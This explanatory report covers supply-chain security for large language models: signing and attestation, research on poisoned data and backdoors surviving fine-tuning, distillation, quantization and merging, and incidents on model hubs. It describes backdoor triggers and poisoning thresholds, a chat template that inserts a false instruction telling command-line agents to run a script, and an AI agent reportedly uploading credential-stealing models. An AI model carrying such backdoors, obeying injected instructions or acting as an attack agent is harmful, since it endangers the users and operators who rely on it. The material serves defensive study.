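# Supply-chain security for large language models: data provenance, dataset commitments and weight attestation

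## What a verifier has to trust in an LLM supply chain

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text using billions of numerical parameters, called weights, whose values are set by training on a large body of text. Few organisations make every part of an LLM themselves. The training text comes largely from the public web, much of the training code comes from open-source projects, and a company that wants a model for its own field usually starts from weights that another organisation has published. An LLM's supply chain is the sequence of parties involved and the files that pass between them. Supply-chain security aims to stop anyone from altering these files unnoticed and to give the final recipient evidence it can check. Whoever checks that evidence is called the verifier.

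### From scraped text to a running server

The supply chain begins with data collection, in which crawlers copy web pages. Cleaning programs then remove duplicates, filter the text and split it into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting its weights until it predicts this text well. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. A variant that needs fewer computing resources leaves the base weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the server adds to the model. Conversion rewrites the weights for the software that will run them. One kind, quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. A hub such as Hugging Face then hosts the files, and a server loads them and answers users.

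Different teams typically handle these stages, and the files sit in storage between one team and the next, according to *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body for AI security. Loose permissions on that storage could let a single insider change the weights and so affect every application built on them. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from agencies of eight countries, also lists hardware and third-party services as parts of the chain, alongside data, models and software.

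A clinic, for example, wants an assistant for drafting letters to patients. A laboratory has trained a base model on scraped text and published the weights. A medical-software company has fine-tuned them on clinical dialogues. A volunteer has quantized the company's model to four bits per weight and uploaded it to a hub, where the clinic finds it. The clinic runs the file on a rented cloud server. The links in this supply chain are the training data (D), the base weights (W0), the fine-tuned weights (W1), the quantized weights (W2) and the server (S).

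| Stage | Artifact it yields | Link | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Cleaned, tokenized text | D | Authors of crawled pages; maintainers of cleaning code; anyone with write access to the store |
| Pretraining | Base weights, tokenizer, configuration | W0 | The laboratory's staff; authors of the training framework and its dependencies |
| Fine-tuning | New weights, or an adapter | W1 | The software company; suppliers of the clinical dialogues |
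| Conversion | Quantized file | W2 | The volunteer; the operator of an automatic conversion service |
| Hosting | The copy that the clinic downloads | W2 | The hub; anyone who takes over the uploader's account |
| Serving | Answers to users | S | The cloud provider; authors of the serving software; an administrator who loads another adapter |

Only the cloud provider has a contract with the clinic. The dataset D has no single author, since a stranger can change its contents by editing a web page before a crawler copies the page.

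*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can reach. A data adversary influences training or evaluation data, an adaptation adversary supplies adapters or fine-tuning examples, and a supply-chain adversary tampers with finished weights, tokenizers or software packages. Research has focused mostly on risks to artifacts such as data and models. Among the works it gathered, *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counted 218 on artifact risks, 11 on platform risks and 8 on toolchain risks, although a flaw in a hub or a conversion tool can affect every model that passes through it.

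A correct W2 on disk still leaves S open, because the clinic's users see only the answers, not the file. *AEX* (2026), which proposes a way to sign the answers of LLM services, cites an audit method that has been used to show that many services' outputs deviated from those of the model they were meant to offer.

### The cryptographic tools

A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a short digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters that begin 185f8db3. A forty-gigabyte weight file also gives 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so a matching digest is good evidence of a matching file.

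The digest helps the clinic only if it comes from a source the clinic has reason to trust, and a digital signature lets the clinic check the source. The software company keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature on the digest of W1. (If a model has many files, the company signs a list of their digests.) Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the digest, and nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes this check. A signature made with a stolen key also passes, as does the company's own signature on a bad model.

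A producer that wants to lock in a piece of data today and reveal it later, or only to an auditor, can publish a commitment. The software company could hash its clinical dialogues together with a long random number and publish the result. This commitment is binding, because the company cannot later find other dialogues that match the published value, and hiding, because outsiders learn nothing about the dialogues from it. Without the random number, an outsider who knew that a record contained either "diabetic: yes" or "diabetic: no" could hash both versions and see which one matched.

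A hash tree extends this to large collections. For four records with digests h1 to h4, and with H as the hash function, the company computes

root = H( H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4) ).

Changing one letter in the third record changes h3, then the value above it, then the root. The root therefore fixes all four records. The company can also show that one record belongs to the set without handing over the other records, and the number of digests this requires grows only with the logarithm of the set's size.

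None of this reveals a stolen key. A transparency log, a public record whose entries cannot be removed, is meant to help. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* gives the example of a fictional phone maker that logs the digest and version number of each software update. Its phones install an update only if the log holds a matching entry. This check alone does little to stop a thief with the company's key, who can sign a false update and log a matching entry. The log helps only if the company's security team compares every entry with its own list of releases and replaces the key when it finds a digest it does not recognise.

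Each of these checks ends at a root of trust, something the verifier accepts without further proof. *Roots of Trust*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, defines them as highly reliable hardware, firmware and software components that perform critical security functions. It recommends them because a flaw in any layer beneath a security mechanism can undo that mechanism. In a model's supply chain, a key or an organisation can fill the same role. If the clinic takes the software company's public key from the company's website, the clinic's root of trust includes the website and whoever can edit it.

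Two other tools rely on the same foundations. One is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The software company could in principle use one to prove that W1 came from the committed dialogues without revealing the dialogues or the weights.

In hardware attestation, a chip uses an internal key to sign a report of what software and data a machine has loaded. The clinic could use this report to check that S has loaded W2, provided the clinic trusts the chip's manufacturer.

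### Claims, and who believes them

Signed statements differ in how much they assert, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) divides them into three kinds. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest, for example when the software company states that W1 is the file with this digest. A provenance claim describes how the model was made, for example that the company made W1 from W0 and a named set of dialogues by a given process. A property claim attributes some quality to the model, such as a score on a medical examination. The coalition ends all three with the words "as attested by identity A", because a claim is only as trustworthy as the party making it.

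The coalition recommends what it calls the claimant model for using them. The producer signs its claims. The consumer first decides whether it trusts the producer, then validates the signature, and only then treats the claims as believable. If a claim turns out to be false, the consumer trusts the producer less afterward. Each consumer writes its own policy, and no central authority decides which claims are true. For example, the clinic might accept integrity claims only from the software company and refuse property claims from anyone who sells the model.

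The idea comes from work on transparency logs. The *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for the log software Trillian, describes two roles that the coalition's short account does not emphasize. Besides the claimant and the believer, there is a verifier, who can find out whether the claim is true, and an arbiter, who acts when it is false. With web certificates, the claimant is a certificate authority, which states that a key belongs to a domain, and the believer is the browser that accepts this statement. The verifier is the domain's owner, since only the owner can tell whether the authority had permission to issue the certificate. The arbiter is the browser's maker, which can remove a bad authority from its list. Logs were introduced because domain owners could not object to certificates they never saw.

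Trillian also requires that claims be falsifiable, but some claims about LLMs are hard to test. Anyone who holds W1 can test an integrity claim in minutes by hashing the file. To test a provenance claim directly, a verifier needs the training data, which the company may be unable to share, and enough computing power to repeat the training. A benchmark score can be tested if the benchmark is public, but there is no comparable test for the claim that W1 contains no backdoor. Trillian distinguishes believers who act at once and rely on lies being discovered later ("trust but verify") from those who wait for verification before they act. The clinic can follow the first strategy only for claims that someone is able and willing to check.

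Signing a model file eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering it if the consumer verifies the signature, ideally both after download and again just before loading, as the Coalition for Secure AI advises. But the coalition's claim that signing "completely eliminated" this risk goes further than its argument supports. The software company's signature on W1 does not cover W2, the volunteer's quantized file, which has a different digest by design.

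### Why weights are harder to check than compiled programs

An analyst can disassemble a compiled program and find the instruction that sends passwords to an attacker, but cannot trace a model's behaviour this way because what it has learned is spread across all its weights. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that changes to a few weights may have little noticeable effect until, past some threshold, behaviour shifts sharply. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, from a widely used list of security risks, calls models "binary black boxes" and warns that static inspection reveals little about them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) points out that hubs mix weights with loaders and other programs. Scanners can examine this code, but a clean result is not evidence that the weights are safe.

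A verifier who cannot read a compiled program can rebuild it from source and compare the bytes. This is routine for the Debian operating system, where over 96% of packages give identical bytes when testers build them twice under deliberately different conditions. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) contrasts this figure with the state of language models. Rebuilding a base model means repeating its training, and organisations measure the computation that requires in hours on specialised processors. A clinic will not do that for a laboratory's W0, and very few other organisations could.

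Even a verifier who could pay to repeat the training run might not get bit-identical weights. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Training splits such sums across many processors, which can combine them in a different order on each run, and each training step builds on the rounded results of earlier ones.

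Even quantization, which is far simpler than training, can produce different bytes from the same weights on different machines. Liu and Tsai quantized one fixed weight file into four formats on an Apple machine and on a Linux machine with a different processor type. Ten repeats on the same machine with the same program always matched, but three of the four formats differed between the machines. The cause was a compiler option that fuses a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. With the option off, all four formats matched. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 0.06% in the one model they tested, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

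The remedy takes few resources, but publishers do not record what a verifier would need to apply it. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for running models locally. For 148 of them, an outsider could in principle obtain the source weights and calibration data, but none recorded the full build environment, so none met the conditions for an attributable rebuild. This zero measures disclosure, whereas Debian's 96% measures success at rebuilding. When Liu and Tsai supplied the compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, they rebuilt seven of eight test files bit for bit on x86 processors. For W2 the obstacle is mostly missing documentation, while for W0 it is also cost, and for D it is often that the data is unavailable.

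### Authenticity and fitness

The clinic needs to know whether the model on its server is the one its producers claim it is, and whether that model is fit to draft letters to patients. Digests, signatures and provenance records bear on the first question, and they can be perfect even if the model is dangerous. NCSC New Zealand warns that a hash or signature checks a file only against its source and does not detect changes made before publication. The Coalition for Secure AI likewise says that signing does not by itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

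If the software company's W1 already contains a backdoor and the volunteer quantizes it honestly, a verifier who rebuilds W2 gets exactly the published file. Liu and Tsai therefore say that rebuilding cannot detect this attack. Property claims help, but they can still miss a backdoor. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker fine-tunes an open model to remove its safety features, trains it to score well on safety benchmarks and leaves narrow triggers in place. The attacker could truthfully sign claims about the digest, the parent model and the benchmark score.

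A failed authenticity check does not prove harm either. If the clinic rebuilds W2 on another type of processor and gets different bytes, the volunteer may have tampered with the file or may have used another compiler setting. The clinic still has reason to establish authenticity first, because test results apply only to the exact weights tested. If it evaluates W1 and then serves W2, it is running a file that it has not examined.

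## How poisoned data and backdoored weights reach later models

Several parties change the clinic's model between the laboratory's data scrape and the clinic's server, and an early compromise reaches patients only if it survives those changes. Researchers test this by poisoning a model themselves, adding training examples that teach it something unwanted, and then measuring what remains after the next step. Most of them plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the behaviour appears.

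The experimenters know the trigger, but the clinic would not. Most of their models have 13 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than the largest models in use. Their results show what can happen along the chain, but do not estimate how many published models carry a backdoor.

### From scraped data to base weights

To compromise the weights W0 through the training dataset D, an attacker has to get poisoned pages into the scrape. Researchers used to express how much poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. This implied that large models are hard to poison, since 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens.

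Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, counted poisoned documents instead. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. For each size, they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger, and trained every configuration three times.

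A backdoor counted as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same training batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model then made fewer updates on poisoned text.

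So a larger D does not reduce the laboratory's risk. A cleaning program that removes 90% of an attacker's pages still fails if 250 get through. However, Souly and colleagues tested only two simple behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more poisoned data. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. All three versions of it started near 100% success, but the speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison. With only three versions, they drew no general rule.

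Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors outlast the training that turns a base model into an assistant. An earlier study did. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They then trained these models on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers, as developers do to make a model helpful and safe. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of four attacks still had a measurable effect afterward:

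- Gibberish after a trigger appeared in up to 100% of answers.
- A trigger that makes the model repeat its private instructions leaked more text than a handwritten attack on clean models, except in the smallest model.
- A preference for certain products or false facts, which needs no trigger, also persisted.
- A trigger for answering harmful requests did not measurably persist, although the triggered answers often became incoherent.

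The third attack would matter most to the clinic, because a learned preference for one brand of inhaler could appear in any letter about asthma, even if the attacker never contacted the server.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack with less and less poison, and it still persisted at 0.001% of the data. That is a million tokens, fairly close to the 420,000 that were enough for Souly and colleagues. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues used much shorter documents and measured success at a later stage, but in both cases the amount needed is small enough for one person with a few websites to publish.

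The failure of the harmful-request trigger offers limited reassurance, because Zhang and colleagues used only about 5% of the data in a full training run and suspect that their models were too weak to learn such a complex pattern. They contrast their result with the 2024 "sleeper agents" study by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors survived safety training. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, with large amounts of malicious data, so their models may have learned the behaviour more firmly.

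### From base weights to fine-tuned weights

The software company might hope that its own clean dialogues would overwrite a backdoor in W0. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this with agents, models that call software tools or operate a web browser. They gave retail customer service agents a backdoor that made them send a user's private information to an outside server, then fine-tuned the agents on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. Each set contained 70 airline customer service examples, and the rest showed general tool use.

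The attack success rate stayed above 90% in all three cases. For web browsing, Boisvert and colleagues trained on a clean version of the dataset they had poisoned, which should have made the attack easier to remove, but the success rate stayed at 100%. It also stayed at 100% when they trained only an adapter on 500 or 1,000 clean examples. The agents initially improved at their legitimate tasks, so a developer tracking only task scores would have seen no sign of the attack.

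One explanation is that the clean data did not contain the trigger, so training never directly corrected the model's hidden response to it. In a further experiment consistent with this explanation, Boisvert and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a backdoored agent on 200 clean retail tasks, rewarding it only for completing the task. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

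The fine-tuning result has two weaknesses as a guide to W1. First, half of the retail data and a quarter of the web data was poisoned, far more than an outsider could usually supply. Second, the clean fine-tuning of the full retail models used a tenth of the learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights) that Boisvert and colleagues used to plant the backdoor. More forceful training might have removed more of the backdoor. The reinforcement-learning test started from a more realistic model, with a poison rate of 5%, or 200 examples.

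Fine-tuning weakened a backdoor much more in *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026). The trigger was the length of the input, with no special words. Once the input was long enough, the model revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator gives it. Wen and colleagues planted the backdoor with a programming dataset and then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, which reduced attack success to about 40%. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base.

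The 40% is the success rate on triggered inputs given to one derived model, not the share of derived models that would inherit the backdoor. A 40% success rate also offers little protection against an attacker who can try again. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

The type of trigger may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Clean data rarely contains an attacker's special phrase, but it does contain long inputs whose correct answers contradict a backdoor triggered by length. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues added contradicting examples while planting a backdoor. With 100 of them, the attack's success rate fell to 78% when the trigger was one exact length, but only to 95% when it was any length above a threshold. A defender who knew the trigger could write such examples, but a company that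 downloads W0 does not know it.

Fine-tuning can also introduce the compromise. If the retail agents are a guide, a supplier of clinical dialogues would need little access. In the retail tests, the backdoor never appeared when 40 poisoned examples were added to about 4,000 clean ones. With 80 it appeared in 1% of tests, and with 100 in 97%. Souly and colleagues also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

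A backdoor planted with examples from one field does not always work in another. Boisvert and colleagues planted one with retail examples at a 5% poisoning rate and tested it on airline tasks. It succeeded in 82% of tests on a 7-billion-parameter model and 1% on a 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model had also learned the backdoor less well, with 47% success on retail tasks.

### From a teacher to a student

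The software company might also want a small model that can run on the clinic's own computers. It could train one by distillation, in which a small model, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's text alone or also from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The student starts from its own weights, so the teacher's weights are never copied into its file.

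In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) started with six backdoored versions of Llama 2 whose triggers make them answer harmful requests. They used each as a teacher and distilled it into a clean Llama 2 student with Alpaca, a public set of instructions. Attack success was between 10% and 93% in the teachers and below 6% in every student. The words that make up the triggers appeared in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions, so the students saw almost no examples of how their teachers respond to the triggers.

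De Muri and colleagues warn against taking comfort from this. They also built triggers from words that are common separately but rare together. The complete trigger seldom appears during distillation, so the teacher's answers look normal, but each word slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities and the student copies these shifts. In the most successful case, the student gave harmful answers to about 60% of harmful requests containing the trigger. Removing instructions containing any of the trigger words weakened the transfer.

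The results varied by model. Between two Llama 2 models, the trigger's success rate on harmful requests fell from 96% in the teacher to 25% in the student. A Mistral student of the same kind of teacher gave harmful answers to 21% of requests with or without the trigger, so it had become less safe but had not inherited a backdoor. A trigger for answering in French transferred better. It worked 50% to 69% of the time in three pairs of models, and the students rarely answered in French without it.

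In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied distillation with prompts that do contain the trigger, as they might if a company collects prompts from the public. The trigger was a rare two-letter string, and the hidden behaviour was a fixed refusal. They distilled teachers with 3 or 4 billion parameters into students with 0.5 or 1 billion, using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger.

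A student that refuses after the trigger might refuse after any odd string, so Sumit and colleagues also tested six other two-letter strings. They define selectivity as

S = (refusal rate with the trigger) − (average refusal rate with the six other strings).

A value of 1 means that the trigger always works and the other strings never do. A value of 0 means that the trigger has no special effect. They also trained students with no teacher at all, on human-written answers to the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered ones. With the trigger at the end of the prompt, the average selectivity was:

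| Model family | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |

The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher. If an attacker can supply both prompts and answers, vetting the teacher does not protect these students. The Qwen student, the smallest, needed the teacher to learn the backdoor. The Qwen teacher refused after 99% of both the triggers and the other strings, so its score near zero does not mean that it was safe.

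When the prompts contained no triggers, selectivity stayed within 0.004 of zero in every family, which agrees with the first result of De Muri and colleagues. Together the two studies suggest that a student inherits a rare trigger only if the trigger appears in the distillation prompts or an attacker has built it from words that already appear there.

An auditor who tests a student model the same way as its teacher could still miss an inherited backdoor. The Gemma teachers had learned the trigger at the end of a prompt, but they also reacted to it in the middle in 44% to 89% of cases. Their students reacted in 85% to 88% of cases when the trigger was at the end, but in only 10% to 14% when it was in the middle. Sumit and colleagues therefore recommend testing several positions in the prompt, comparing teacher and student on the same inputs, and training a student without the teacher.

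Even a teacher model with clean weights can pass on an attack. Boisvert and colleagues placed hidden instructions in websites and tools, then had teacher agents gather training examples from them. The teachers sometimes followed the instructions, and their recorded actions were used to train student models. After training, students that encountered the same instructions leaked private information in 92% of web tests and 100% of customer-service tests, up from 41% and 17%. The best of four screening programs caught 69% of the poisoned web examples but missed about 370. In a related experiment, 225 poisoned examples had been enough for the backdoor to start working.

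Sumit et al. and De Muri et al. both point to another route, which Cloud et al. named subliminal learning in 2025. A student model can pick up a teacher's trait from seemingly unrelated data, such as number sequences, if they share a base model. A filter that searches for the trait by name would let such data through. But these traits are active while the teacher writes the training data, whereas a backdoor is normally dormant. In the first test by De Muri et al., the rare triggers did not transfer even though the teachers and students were all Llama 2 models, so a shared base alone does not seem to be enough to transfer a backdoor.

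### Quantization and merging

The volunteer who makes W2 does no training, but shrinking the file by quantization can still change the model's decisions. Quantization rounds every weight to the nearest value that the format allows.

Suppose a format allows only multiples of 0.5, and a model refuses a request when the score a·x + b·y is negative. In W1, a = 0.3 and b = −0.2. For an input with x = 1 and y = 2, the score is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the model refuses. In W2, a becomes 0.5 and b becomes 0, so the score is 0.5 and the model complies.

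Real formats have finer steps, and real models have billions of weights, whose rounding errors mostly cancel out. But the errors may not cancel on every input, and someone can choose weights for which they do not. In the example, any a between 0.25 and 0.75 and any b between −0.25 and 0.25 give the same quantized pair. Many versions of W1 therefore produce the same W2, and some of those versions refuse the request while others comply. A dishonest producer could in principle search them for one that passes the company's tests but becomes harmful once an honest volunteer quantizes it.

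A check on W1 therefore does not reliably show how W2 behaves, even if the signature on W1 is valid and a rebuild of W2 matches. Similar benchmark scores for W1 and W2 do not rule out a backdoor that quantization activates, because it may stay hidden until a question contains the trigger. The clinic or someone it trusts has to test W2 itself, preferably with the software that will run it. Rounding could also disable a backdoor in W1 by chance, in which case testing only W2 would miss a danger to everyone who uses W1.

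Merging raises a similar problem. It combines models without further training, often by averaging their weights. If one company's model is W0 + A and another's is W0 + B, where A and B are the changes from fine-tuning, the simplest merge is

W0 + A/2 + B/2.

The merged weights keep half of the change that introduced A's backdoor, and B's changes may also affect it. A model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights, so the backdoor may disappear, weaken or keep working. A backdoor in W0 itself is not halved, because both parents contain all of W0. Testing the two parents cannot show what happened to a backdoor in the merge. The same problem arises when a user attaches an adapter trained on W0 to W1, because perhaps nobody has tested that combination.

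### One base, many descendants

The clinic's chain is one path through what is usually a tree of models. If 50 companies fine-tune W0 and volunteers convert each result into four quantized formats, W0 has 250 descendants. Boisvert and colleagues argue that one compromised base model could spread a backdoor to thousands of deployments, because the industry relies on few suppliers. They project this from the structure of the market, and their experiments did not count infected models. The persistence results also suggest that the trigger would work almost always in some descendants, sometimes in others and not at all in the rest.

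A tree of weights also leaves out ancestry that models share through their data. Zhang and colleagues note that Wikipedia is part of virtually every pretraining dataset, and developers often give it extra weight. Two laboratories could therefore train base models separately on the same poisoned pages. If the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant across model sizes, a set large enough for one laboratory's model may be large enough for the other's, even if the second model is much bigger. Developers also reuse public instruction sets such as Alpaca for distillation, so student models with unrelated teachers can share poisoned prompts.

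This complicates any recall. If the laboratory discovers a backdoor in W0 and publishes the digest of the bad file, the digest will match exact copies of W0 but none of its 250 descendants. The clinic would not learn that W2 is affected unless the volunteer had recorded that W2 came from W1 and the software company had recorded that W1 came from W0.

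## Attacks on model files, model hubs and build tools

A model download can harm the clinic even if nobody has tampered with what the model learned. Besides weights, the folder the clinic gets from a hub can contain a configuration file, a tokenizer, a prompt template and Python programs, some of which run on the clinic's server. An attacker who controls one of these can target passwords or patient files directly, without training a model.

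### Code that runs when a model loads

Opening a weight file can run a program. PyTorch, a widely used training library, traditionally saved weights in Python's pickle format, which stores objects together with instructions for rebuilding them. Python carries out whatever instructions the file contains when it opens it. The safetensors format removes this danger because it holds only numbers and a list of their names and shapes.

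A model folder can be unsafe even if its weights are in a safe format. Some models need Python code that the standard libraries lack, so their configuration file names a program in the same folder. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run this program only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how the security company JFrog caught an AI agent publishing models that used both routes in November 2026. On 24 November, a new account uploaded a supposed fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2. Instead of weights, the folder contained a program for stealing passwords and keys, both as custom code and in two pickle files. Fourteen seconds later, the program ran on the machine that had made it and posted that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. JFrog concluded with high confidence from these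 secrets that the uploader was ARTEX, an agent for attacking computer systems, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but nobody has identified the person directing it.

Five hours later the same account published a second model, which contained no weights. A scanner that looks for dangerous pickle files would find nothing there, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a victim. Default settings would also have protected most users, because PyTorch has blocked such pickle files by default since version 2.6 and trust_remote_code is normally off. But the second model's code could still have stolen from anyone who turned on trust_remote_code without reading the code first.

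### The gap between checking and loading

The trust_remote_code option protects a user only if the library checks the same files that it later runs. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, showed that Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, did not ensure this. Users download Diffusers about 7 million times a month. It loaded a model in three steps:

1. It fetched the configuration file and checked whether the repository asked to run custom code.
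2. It fetched the rest of the repository in a separate request.
3. It loaded what had arrived, without repeating the check.

By default, each request fetched the latest version from the hub. If the repository's owner replaced harmless files with harmful ones between the two requests, the library checked the harmless version but ran the harmful one. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In Zaban and Shani's tests, the gap between requests lasted about 0.3 seconds and existed only when the user's computer did not already have a copy of the files. An attacker would find it hard to target a specific user this way, but could catch some users of a popular repository by chance.

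The related flaws let custom code run unchecked without depending on timing. In one, the check and the loader used different rules to recognise custom code, so the loader could run a program that the check had missed. In others, the library never ran the check. OSV's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-44513* traces these to the check's position inside the download step, which was skipped when a user loaded a model from a local folder. This matters for careful organisations, which often copy models to their own storage as a precaution.

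Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, by moving the check to the point where the library loads code. Zaban and Shani published the full account in July. The public GCVE record (2026) for the timing flaw lists a proof of concept and no attacks.

They also reported a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models, which matters more to the clinic. After a user agreed to run a repository's code, some loading routes could fetch a newer version than the one the user had reviewed. The library printed a warning but still ran the newer code.

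Zaban and Shani advise users to pin a revision, which means requesting one exact version of the repository. Pinning closes the timing gap in Diffusers because both requests then return files from the same version. Pinning does not help if that version already contains the harmful program.

### Prompt templates and hidden programs

A chat model reads a conversation as one long text. The chat template, a small program supplied with the model, assembles that text before every reply. It marks which words came from the user and can add words that the user never sees. A GGUF file such as W2 contains both the template and the weights.

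Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models from two actors. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so fewer people may have been affected than the title, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, suggests.

One actor's templates checked the user's message for a certain phrase. If it appeared, they inserted a false system instruction that directed any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The weights were untouched and a clean template would remove the behavior, though to a tester it would look like a backdoor in the weights.

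The other actor appended a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely to two model files, after the last weights, where loading software never reads. The models worked normally. Days later the actor rewrote the templates so that the models began each answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would start the hidden program. A user who had inspected the original template would have found nothing wrong.

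Safetensors blocks the hidden program because its loader rejects files with unexplained bytes. It does not prevent the template attack, because models in that format keep the template in a separate file. If the software company signed only the weight file, someone could replace the template and the signature would still pass. The digests therefore have to cover every file in the folder.

### Names that lead to the wrong files

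In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal data in text. Within weeks, an impostor was on Hugging Face as Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the impostor's model page was nearly identical to OpenAI's but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords and other credentials.

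The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. Nobody has published a count of the people who ran the script, and the download count is a poor estimate of that number.

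The inflated figures could still have drawn in real users. The CyberSec Guru's *Malicious “OpenAI Privacy Filter” Hits #1 on Hugging Face* notes that the trending list depends on downloads and likes, and people take a high position as a sign of trust. The article also says that Hugging Face's scanners concentrate on weight files, which would explain why an ordinary script got past them. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also linked six other repositories to a nearly identical script. A different account had uploaded them on 24 April, about two weeks before the discovery.

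A correct name can lead to the wrong files too. Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner's account name and the model's own name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the account name again and upload a different model at the old address.

Users would notice an outage between the deletion and the new registration. But if the organisation had first transferred its models to another account, users might notice nothing, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one and software that uses the old name keeps working. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect ends and the same requests fetch the stranger's model.

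Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud services that let customers deploy Hugging Face models, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They registered abandoned names that the services still listed and uploaded models containing code that opened a connection back to them. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environment where each service ran them. They removed the code afterward. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names that anyone could re-register.

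After Saraf and Balassiano published their report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared and blocking those models from deployment. Anyone who fetches a model by name alone is still at risk if a stranger takes over the name. The researchers recommend pinning the model to a commit, a saved version whose identifier Git computes from the files' contents and history. The stranger cannot reproduce the old identifier with different files, so a pinned request should fail after a takeover.

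### Packages that the server installs

The clinic's server also depends on software packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A malicious package can read anything the program that installed it can read.

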